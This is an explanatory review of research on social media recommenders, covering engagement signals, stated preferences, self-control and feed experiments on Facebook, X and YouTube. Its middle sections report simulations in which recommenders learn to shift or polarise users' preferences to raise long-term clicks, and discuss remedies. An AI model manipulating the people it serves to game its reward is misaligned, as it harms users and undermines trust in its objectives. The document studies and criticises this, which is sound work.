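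A newer study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the type of engagement matters a great deal. The researchers asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition, caring or achievement. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, then checked which of those posts the algorithm promoted. Because the comparison covered only followed accounts, posts by strangers could not explain the result.

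People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 between the values they held and the values in the posts. But the algorithm tended to promote posts expressing values that mattered less to the user, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

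Likes and reposts correlated with people's values (0.22 to 0.41), but replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People seem to like posts they agree with and reply to posts they want to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but under Twitter's 2023 weights a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

If this explanation is right, part of the problem is which behaviour the platform chose to reward. But the evidence is thin. It comes from 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say an experiment is still needed to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

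### How much use comes from poor self-control?

Surveys about individual posts cannot show whether people spend too long on a platform by their own standards. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied this question with a randomised experiment in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their future screen time. Someone who can stop whenever she wants does not need such a limit, so a person who sets one and keeps it probably expects to want more screen time tomorrow than she now thinks she should have.

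According to Brown's summary of the results, 78% of participants set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. The limits cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Another part of the experiment temporarily paid people to use social media less. They kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is also a habit. Participants also reported that they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to put off other tasks, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR).

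From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, meaning that use would fall by that much if people kept to the amount they would have chosen in advance. The same three economists still put the share at about a third in a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026).

The 31% depends on an economic model, whereas the 16% is a measured effect of the limits on screen time. There is good reason to expect the model's figure to be higher, because the experiment also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, and those who underestimate the problem will set limits that are too loose. Still, the model's exact figure could change under different assumptions about how people think about their future behaviour.

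A third is a lot of unwanted use, but about two-thirds does not come from poor self-control. People might give up some of the rest if their friends did too. The estimate also covers social media as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much unwanted use a different ranking would remove. Other causes would remain, such as notifications, boredom and having a phone within reach.

Allcott and colleagues compared what people chose in advance with what they did in the moment. Setting a limit is an action with real consequences, so it reveals a preference just as scrolling does. Giving the advance choice more weight takes a further judgement. Most people would probably accept that judgement about their own phones, given that 78% acted on it.

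### What young adults want from news

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) looked for a similar gap in the news choices of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. The posts included trustworthy news, fact-checks and science, as well as conspiracy theories and posts from strongly partisan pages.

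Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. One participant remembered liking a conspiracy post once and then getting many similar posts they did not want.

The study cannot show how common this gap is. The final sample had only 20 people, and the researchers had excluded the four who showed no gap. The criterion for a gap was also easy to meet. Participants had one if they engaged with low-quality news and gave that type of post no more than one coin. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to only 1.25 each, so a person with no strong views could qualify with a single tap.

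The follow-up interviews are more useful for understanding what people mean when they state a preference. Each participant built a feed from 15 posts for an invented young person, such as a liberal activist or a conservative. These feeds were even less similar to an engagement ranking than randomly ordered feeds were, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top. Participants mostly talked about balance and accuracy, and few mentioned entertainment, but they did not always choose one over the other. One participant allowed some entertainment but not people insulting each other.

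### The case for behavioural data

Kim and colleagues asked participants to choose for an invented person because people who describe their own tastes may try to look good. Economists commonly give this reason for trusting behaviour more than words. It is easy to tell a researcher that you want more science, but watching a science video takes ten minutes that you could have used for something else. Choosing for someone else reduces the temptation to flatter oneself, but it creates another difficulty, because many of us would put more fact-checks in a stranger's feed than in our own.

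People can also fail to get what they say they want because they lack the knowledge to choose it. Two participants in Kim and colleagues' study set out to build an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable. They chose attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement ranking would have. Other participants pointed out that many people have no firm preferences about news, or have preferences that change from day to day. Brown notes that some preferences form only when someone asks about them, in which case a survey partly creates the preferences it is supposed to measure.

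Ranking by stated preferences can have social drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of the roughly twenty that person had rated. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulated feed also showed fewer tweets from political opponents.

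This may accurately reflect what people want, but giving it to them could still leave them with a more one-sided view of politics. The feeds in Kim and colleagues' study were as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, but participants were choosing posts for someone else from a deliberately balanced set. In the Twitter audit, the engagement ranking had picked half of the tweets in the pool, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce.

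The most practical argument for using clicks is that they are plentiful. A platform has to rank thousands of posts for a user every day, but it can ask her about only a few a month. Surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, according to Kleinberg and colleagues. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a report on a workshop of 18 specialists from platforms and research institutions, lists data quantity and quality among the main barriers to using signals other than engagement.

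Scarce data harms some users more than others. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies a recommender whose only objective is to please its users but which has unreliable information about their tastes. Suppose 10 out of 100 listeners prefer jazz and 90 prefer pop, and a signal about each listener is right 80% of the time. The signal will point to jazz for 8 jazz fans and, wrongly, for 18 pop fans. A listener whose signal points to jazz therefore has only an 8 in 26 chance, or 31%, of being a jazz fan. The recommender does best on average by playing pop to everybody, so the jazz fans never hear jazz.

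A second, independent signal that also pointed to jazz would raise the chance to 64%, and the system would recommend jazz to the listener. Clicks can supply that signal within minutes, whereas the next survey answer may be weeks away. A platform that discarded its behavioural data and relied on a few survey answers could serve people with unusual tastes worst. Haupt's result depends on the signal being equally reliable for both groups. If the signal is more accurate for the minority, minority content can receive more than its share.

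More clicks only help with errors that are independent of each other. If people tend to reply to posts that annoy them, a million replies will give a platform a very precise estimate of what annoys people rather than what they want. A much smaller survey can reveal that error, even if it collects too little data to rank anyone's feed. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check whether changes that increase engagement also leave users more satisfied. The platform can keep learning from clicks if they do, but has reason to rely on clicks less if they don't.

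## Can a recommender change what people want?

Clicks and surveys can only reveal preferences people already have, but people also acquire new ones from what they see. Someone who has never thought about sourdough might watch three videos about it and start baking. A recommender that learns from their clicks will record the new interest, which it may have caused by recommending the videos.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the best way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", because it is easier to show predictable users things they will click on. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes this passage. Whether a system has an incentive to change preferences depends largely on how far into the future it optimises for clicks.

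### One click ahead or many

Suppose a user clicks on topic A with probability 0.5 and on topic B with probability 0.4, but seeing B once raises her probability of clicking on it to 0.8. The platform has two recommendations to make. A short-sighted system, which maximises the next click, shows A twice and expects 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks. A far-sighted system, which maximises total clicks, shows B twice and expects 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. Showing B lowers the expected clicks from the first recommendation by 0.1 but raises those from the second by 0.3. The far-sighted system therefore turns her into someone who clicks more, although its builders only specified clicks as the goal.

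A longer horizon makes smaller changes worthwhile. If one showing raised B only to 0.55, the first step would lose 0.1 clicks and each later step would gain 0.05, so showing B would increase total clicks only with more than three recommendations. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a user can make a one-way change from one set of preferences to another. If the system can get a higher average reward from her after the change than it ever could before, the best policy is to cause the change, provided the horizon is long enough.

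A recommender that plans ahead can also protect users. Suppose a clickbait headline has a 0.6 chance of a click, but the disappointed user then has only a 0.3 chance of clicking on the next item, whatever it is. A system that maximises only the next click shows the clickbait and gets 0.9 expected clicks instead of 1.0, while one that maximises total clicks avoids it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

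A short-sighted system can also change what people want. If it happens to show B once, perhaps to gather data, B will then do better than A, and the system will keep showing it. The user ends up with the same preferences, but the system had no incentive to show B the first time.

Engineers usually build far-sighted recommenders with reinforcement learning, a way of training software to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the system has a *state* (typically a record of what the user has recently seen and done), takes an *action* (a recommendation) and receives a *reward* (such as a click). Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected value of

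r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the next one and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. When γ is 0, the system is short-sighted. In the two-topic example, showing B first gives a higher discounted total reward if 0.4 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true when γ is above one third.

A recommender can learn a policy that changes what people want without having a concept of preference. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, makes a recommendation more likely if high rewards followed it. If people click more after seeing an item, training makes the system more likely to recommend that item, whatever the reason for the extra clicks. Large platforms often train on records of an earlier recommender's choices, and correct for the difference between the two policies by giving more weight to choices that the new one would make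 more often than the old one. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies this method to whole sessions. If training counts only the rewards within a session, the system is not rewarded for developing a taste that takes months to form.

### Incentives that nobody intended

Short-sighted training, a seemingly simple safeguard, can fail. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note that a recommender can become more accurate either because it gets better at predicting its users or because its users become easier to predict. Users can become easier to predict because their interests change or because different people use the service. For example, a news site that publishes inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers, and its recommender will then appear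 to have improved.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the training method gives the system no way to learn to act on it. To test whether such incentives stay hidden, they used a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and under ordinary training the programs almost never did.

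The researchers then added a second layer of training, which ran many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated, even though each still learned only from the current round. Programs that had happened to cooperate earlier were now scoring well, so the selection step kept them.

The researchers also simulated a news site where seeing an article makes a user more interested in its topic, and where users who like the top article come back more often. Adding the second layer made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Among systems of equal accuracy, the second layer produced extra change only when accuracy was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of change into the simulation, so the results are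 not evidence that real readers behave this way. They found that a different training method can produce more change in users even when the measure of success stays the same.

This could matter for platforms whose rankings look short-sighted, such as X, whose formula scores one post at a time. Platforms use A/B tests to choose between rankings, and a ranking that makes its test group easier to engage could be chosen for that reason. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, but the selection step is similar to the one they studied.

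As a remedy, the researchers rotated the programs between copies of the environment so that none stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the game but not on the simulated news site.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders designed to plan for the long term. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. Two people can make the same clicks for different reasons, so a realistic model has to include interests that the platform cannot observe, and recommendations can change those interests.

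Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The far-sighted system in the two-topic example meets this definition, since it would have shown A if B had stayed at 0.4. It would do so even if B were a harmless topic such as sourdough, so the definition does not separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

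They tested the idea with a simulated recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based on some research on social media, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan. Each such article raised the user's chance of clicking on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75%.

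With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles that they rarely clicked on, and the second half showing them left-wing articles. With right-wing users, it swapped the two kinds of article. Centrists could not be polarised in this simulation, and the system gave them what they already liked. The strategy also generalised to users who had not appeared in training.

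Showing unpopular articles can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles, each with a 40% chance of being clicked, would bring an average of 12 clicks. If showing ten right-wing articles first raised the chance of a click to 75%, the remaining 20 recommendations would bring an average of 15.

However, a much simpler policy earned a similar reward. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever had done best. It also polarised users slightly by accident, since about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side. So the platform would have lost little by avoiding deliberate tampering, but repeated training runs kept producing the tampering policy.

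The simulation differs greatly from a real platform. It had only five users and three sources, and the researchers built the polarising effect into it. They also chose a learning method that is guaranteed to approach the best policy eventually, while the methods used on large platforms have no such guarantee.

### Measuring and penalising the shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that platforms try to predict such changes before releasing a new recommender. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose to estimate each user's current preferences and how these will develop. The platform can then run the new recommender on simulated users and see how their preferences change.

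The second part of the proposal changes the objective. Instead of counting only how much a user values an item at the time, the system adds up three valuations of it:

- by her preferences at the time
- by her initial preferences
- by the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random.

The researchers treat the third set as an approximation of how the user's tastes would have developed "naturally". A recommender now loses points if it leads her to like things that the other versions of her would not.

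The method was tested on simulated users who gradually adopt whatever preferences are convenient given what they expect to see. The table gives the total value of the chosen items under each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, new objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
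| Far-sighted, new objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary far-sighted recommender produced the most engagement, but users with their original preferences would have got nothing from the items it led them to choose. The new objective fixed this and reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies would accept it voluntarily. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the ordinary short-sighted system.

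These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. When the researchers trained on their learned model instead, the new objective still did far better on the sum of the three valuations, scoring 15.52 compared with 3.36. The learned model's estimate of the lower score was 7.17, so it badly underestimated the harm, but it still ranked the two systems correctly. The researchers had also chosen a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that real people's preferences are more complicated.

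How much weight to give each valuation is another value judgement. In the two-topic example, recommending B twice scores 1.2 by the user's preferences at the time and 0.8 by her initial ones, while recommending A twice scores 1.0 by both. If both valuations count equally, the plans tie at 2.0. Adding initial preferences to the objective prevents the change only if they count for more than the preferences she has at the time.

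### Which changes are harmful?

Any penalty for changing what a user wants needs a baseline, an account of what the user would or should have wanted otherwise. If the baseline is bad, the penalty will apply to ordinary learning as well as harmful influence.

Initial preferences are the simplest choice, but people change their minds for good reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics on her own. A system that stuck to her old profile would serve her poorly. Satisfying someone's initial preferences can also make him miserable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

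Judging by the user's final preferences has the opposite flaw. In another of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first conspiracy video at −100 and, once converted, each later one at +100. If each video counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, the total becomes positive at the third video. If only his final preferences count, it is positive after the first, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion.

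The same numbers could describe a man who hates his first physics lecture but loves every later one, and most people would be glad that somebody made him attend the first. Someone has to judge whether the change was good because, as Carroll and colleagues conclude, the mathematics alone may not settle which preferences should count.

The random recommender has its own problems, although it seems to avoid this judgement. Ideally, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would compare users with people who could see everything on the platform and had full control over how their tastes developed. Nobody can collect such data, so they use random recommendations instead. But a random sample of a platform's videos reflects what people upload, which depends partly on what earlier rankings rewarded. This baseline also penalises the system for good changes in preferences. For example, a teenager who gets much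 further in mathematics than random videos would have taken her has also moved away from her "natural" preferences.

A stricter rule would allow a policy only if every version of the person, before and after any change, thought it at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the only policy this rule allows is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including this one, and find that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful. They are still fairly hopeful, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

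Edelman and colleagues suggest instead separating changes that a person would endorse after reconsidering what matters to her from changes caused by outside pressure or manipulation. This is close to how we judge changes in our friends and, unlike a fixed baseline, it allows for growth. But a platform would need to know why someone's taste had changed, which clicks don't show. It would also need a test of genuine reflection, because the converted Bob may have plenty of reasons to offer.

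Another approach is to remove the system's incentive to change preferences instead of judging the outcome. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose scoring each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. If the default is to show topic A, the chance of a click on B stays at 0.4 in the calculation. Showing B twice then scores 0.8 and showing A twice scores 1.0, so the system no longer has an incentive to change the user's preferences. They can still change for other reasons, such as a good argument. Krueger and colleagues think this is often better than giving a system an incentive to keep people as they are.

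However, someone still has to choose the default. Experiments cannot generally measure the quantity that the system is supposed to maximise over several steps, so the platform would have to rely on a model of how users change. The method also removes only the incentive to change users, and a system may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say their approach is safe only where such accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable in this sense, since most people can think critically when they hear from many sides, but that reasoning may not apply to people whose personalised feeds show them only a few.

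### Evidence from live platforms

The simulations show that the incentive exists and that software can learn to follow it, but not how often this happens on real platforms. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent to which recommenders manipulate preferences in practice had "yet to be measured".

YouTube is the best-known case. According to the New Statesman, the Google researcher Minmin Chen told a conference in 2019 that YouTube's Reinforce algorithm could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. The algorithm was designed to broaden people's tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. This shows that the designers meant to influence what people watch, but broader tastes could mean an interest in either jazz or extremism.

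*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists results from YouTube's live experiments with reinforcement learning. The most successful change raised viewing time by 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. The gain could have come from matching videos better to people's existing tastes. To test whether tastes changed, YouTube could give both groups the same feed after the experiment and check whether they responded differently to the same videos, but the survey lists no such comparison. Even a difference wouldn't settle the question, because some users might have learned that YouTube has good videos about sourdough without becoming more interested in sourdough.

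In 2019 the New York Times investigated the case of Caleb Cain, a YouTube user, using interviews with him and a history of more than 12,000 videos he had watched. The AI Incident Database reproduces part of the article. The reporter concluded that YouTube may have helped steer Cain towards the far right, and could in time steer men like him in very different directions. Cain had by then made a video denouncing the far right. One person's viewing history cannot show what he would have watched with a different recommender, let alone that the algorithm had learned to change him because doing so served its objective.

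YouTube denied steering people towards extremes and cited its internal tests. Hmm Daily's *shocking youtube defense makes no sense* (2019) objected that the company appeared to have tested the wrong thing. People who watch an extreme video may then be shown a milder one on average, but the accusation concerned people who start with mild videos.

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a live recommender has learned to change its users' preferences to gain engagement. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders cannot run the necessary tests and platforms have little reason to publish embarrassing results. Still, Russell's claim describes a plausible incentive rather than an established fact about today's platforms. Separately, a feed could change people's attitudes without any learned strategy, and field experiments can test for this.

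### Users who act back

Unlike the simulated users in these studies, real users can notice how a feed is influencing them and click less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who do this. Each user has an innate opinion between −1 and 1. When a user clicks on a recommended item, her next opinion is a weighted average of her innate opinion, her friends' current opinions and the item. When she doesn't click, the average excludes the item.

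Ignoring the influence of friends, suppose a woman's innate opinion is 0 and the platform always recommends articles that express an opinion of 1. Her next opinion is a weighted average of her innate opinion (40%), her previous opinion (30%) and the article's opinion (30%). If she reads everything, her opinion settles at about 0.43. Now suppose she halves her chance of clicking whenever she finds that her opinion is 0.2 or more from where it started. Each article she reads takes her past that limit, so she clicks less and less and her opinion drifts back towards 0.

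Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that clicking falls to zero in this way whenever the recommendations and the friends' opinions are far enough from the user's own. The recommendations may still influence her indirectly through her friends, who keep reading. She also misses content, so the strategy is worthwhile only if she cares enough about keeping her opinions. The platform, which earns a reward for each click, would prefer her to be passive.

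This strategy uses the initial-preferences baseline again, but the user enforces it herself. She is better placed than a platform to tell persuasion from drift, but if she follows the strategy as modelled, she resists good arguments as firmly as bad ones. She also has to remember what she used to think, which is hard when a change is gradual.

Users can also click more than they want to. A jazz fan who keeps getting pop recommendations might play jazz when she would rather have silence, to make her taste clear. This may improve her recommendations, but it makes her clicks a less direct record of what she wants at the time.

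Some people try to influence recommendations on behalf of others. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to promote books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

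Fedorova and colleagues analyse when such campaigns can work. Their recommender infers each person's tastes from those of similar people, using a simplified summary of everybody's ratings. If most users like popular books and a minority likes niche ones, the summary can leave out the minority's tastes, and the minority is offered popular books too. When enough majority users give a niche book extra attention, its pattern becomes strong enough to stay in the summary, and the recommender starts offering the book to the people who would enjoy it. If they give it too much attention, the recommender treats them as niche readers and their own recommendations get worse.

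The researchers also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people record and review books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on data in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers had each added a niche book and up to seven other books by niche authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The test shows that the mechanism can work with a very large group, but not that a typical campaign would succeed, because no real campaign could expect to recruit 80% of such readers.

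The platform can benefit as well, even though campaigners see their clicks as a protest. A company that earns money from engagement gains from the extra activity, and better recommendations give the minority more reason to stay. Readers can coordinate their ratings to promote a neglected book, but anyone can use the same method, including someone who runs a network of bots to push down a rival's book.

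## What do feeds do to users and to politics?

Randomised experiments can test whether a recommender's feed changes its users, even if the recommender has not learned to change them. Most of these experiments concern politics, and they usually compare the platform's ranked feed with one that shows the newest posts first. They often measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

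### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiment took place around the 2020 American presidential election, when Meta let academics change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months.

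People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed. The ranked-feed group spent 73% more time there each day than the average American user, and the chronological group 37% more, according to University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The participants were unusually heavy users to begin with. The chronological group spent some of the time they saved on other apps. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, puts the increase over the whole study at 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube, so the experiment partly replaced one company's recommender with another's.

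The content of the feed changed too. The table shows each kind of content's share of the average feed and how much that share rose or fell in the chronological feed.

| Content | Facebook share | Facebook change | Instagram share | Instagram change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

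Facebook's chronological feed was more civil but more political and less reliable. Yet after three months the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, views on political issues or political knowledge. Iyer reports no difference in turnout either.

Two other experiments from the same project had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. Participants saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other side, but none of the eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. The other experiment removed reshared posts, and with them more than half of the political news. Participants knew less about the news as a result and were no less polarised.

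Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did not know why attitudes stayed the same. They suggested that three months may have been too short, that the platforms may already have influenced attitudes over many years, or that people may get enough political information elsewhere.

The ranked feed in the experiment was also unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, to make unreliable news less visible after the election. Using other data from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. The experiment found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole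 24% fall and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed would usually have about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This is a rough figure, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and their periods only partly overlap.

Even the lower figure would favour the ranked feed. But the comparison of attitudes also used a feed that Meta had temporarily cleaned up, so it may understate how much Facebook's ordinary feed affects people.

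### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Participants in the Meta experiment already had a ranked feed, so the researchers could only measure the effect of removing it. X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could test switching in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited 4,965 active American users through a survey company, without X's involvement, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

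The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
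| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of significant effects in the second column, because the "off" comparison had 3,759 participants and the "on" comparison had 1,206. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction across all the questions on policy and current events combined. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Party identification and affective polarisation did not change in either direction.

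A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some participants. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed, compared with 14.6% of the other feed, while liberal posts made up 33%, compared with 32%. The average ranked feed still contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The shift towards conservative views seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, whose feeds were much more conservative than that average, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

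Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect from switching off the ranked feed to the accounts people follow. Someone who switches to the ranked feed may see a conservative activist's posts, like them and follow the account. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see the activist's posts. Consistent with this, people whom the experiment moved to the ranked feed ended up following a set of accounts that would have given them 60% more posts from conservative accounts in a chronological feed. Long-standing users of the ranked feed had presumably followed such accounts before the experiment began, and switching the feed off did not undo those follows.

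If this is right, the Facebook result means much less than it seems to, because an experiment that removes an algorithm after years of use can find no effect even if the algorithm had a large one at the start. However, the people in the "on" comparison had chosen the chronological feed, while most of the others had kept the default. The first group was also slightly older and better educated. Correcting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who want more control over their feed may also react differently to losing that control. A stronger test would switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people.

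The experiment also does not show why X's ranking favoured conservative posts. It took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promotes whatever political content is most engaging, which at that time and place happened to be conservative. If he is right, the same algorithm could push opinion to the left in another country.

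### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes on YouTube

A filter bubble is a feed that mostly contains views the user already holds. A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that become more and more extreme. Critics have accused YouTube of both, and researchers have often tested the claim with automated accounts that click on one recommendation after another. Such a test can detect a skew in the recommendations, but not whether a viewer would have watched anything milder without them.

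*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) added a comparison between people's own viewing choices and simple viewing rules. It used the viewing histories of 125 people, many chosen because they watched a lot of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched, while the others followed a simple rule, such as always taking the top recommendation.

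On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. In a second test, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

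This is good evidence against a general rabbit hole on YouTube in 2021 and 2022, after the company had changed its ranking in 2019. It is weaker evidence that viewers' own preferences are responsible. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define preference as the partisanship of what the person watched minus the partisanship of what the rule-following account watched. But the person's taste may have come from earlier recommendations, and YouTube probably recommended some of the videos she chose later. If YouTube offers her ten videos and she always picks the most extreme, the result counts as her preference, although she could not have picked that video if YouTube had not offered it.

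Automated accounts cannot show whether recommendations change people's opinions, so *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested human viewers on an imitation of YouTube. Across four experiments, 8,883 Americans watched real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, for 23 minutes on average. In three of the experiments, participants chose each new video from four recommendations. In the "balanced" version, two of these agreed with the last video and two disagreed. In the "slanted" version, three agreed and one disagreed.

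The slanted version changed what people watched but had little effect on what they thought. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Most effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero. In the third experiment, however, the slanted version moved conservatives 0.03 points to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points to the right. The fourth experiment showed participants increasingly extreme videos without letting them choose, and it did not reveal substantial polarisation either.

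Liu and colleagues note that 23 minutes is long for a persuasion experiment. The median exposure in comparable studies was under two minutes, and some of those studies found clear effects. But viewers made at most four choices, so a change of 6 to 12 points amounts to a quarter to half of a video per person, which is unlikely to have changed many minds about guns. The viewers could be persuaded, since moderates' views depended on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. For ethical reasons, the researchers also avoided the subjects that worry critics most, such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism.

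### When users affect each other

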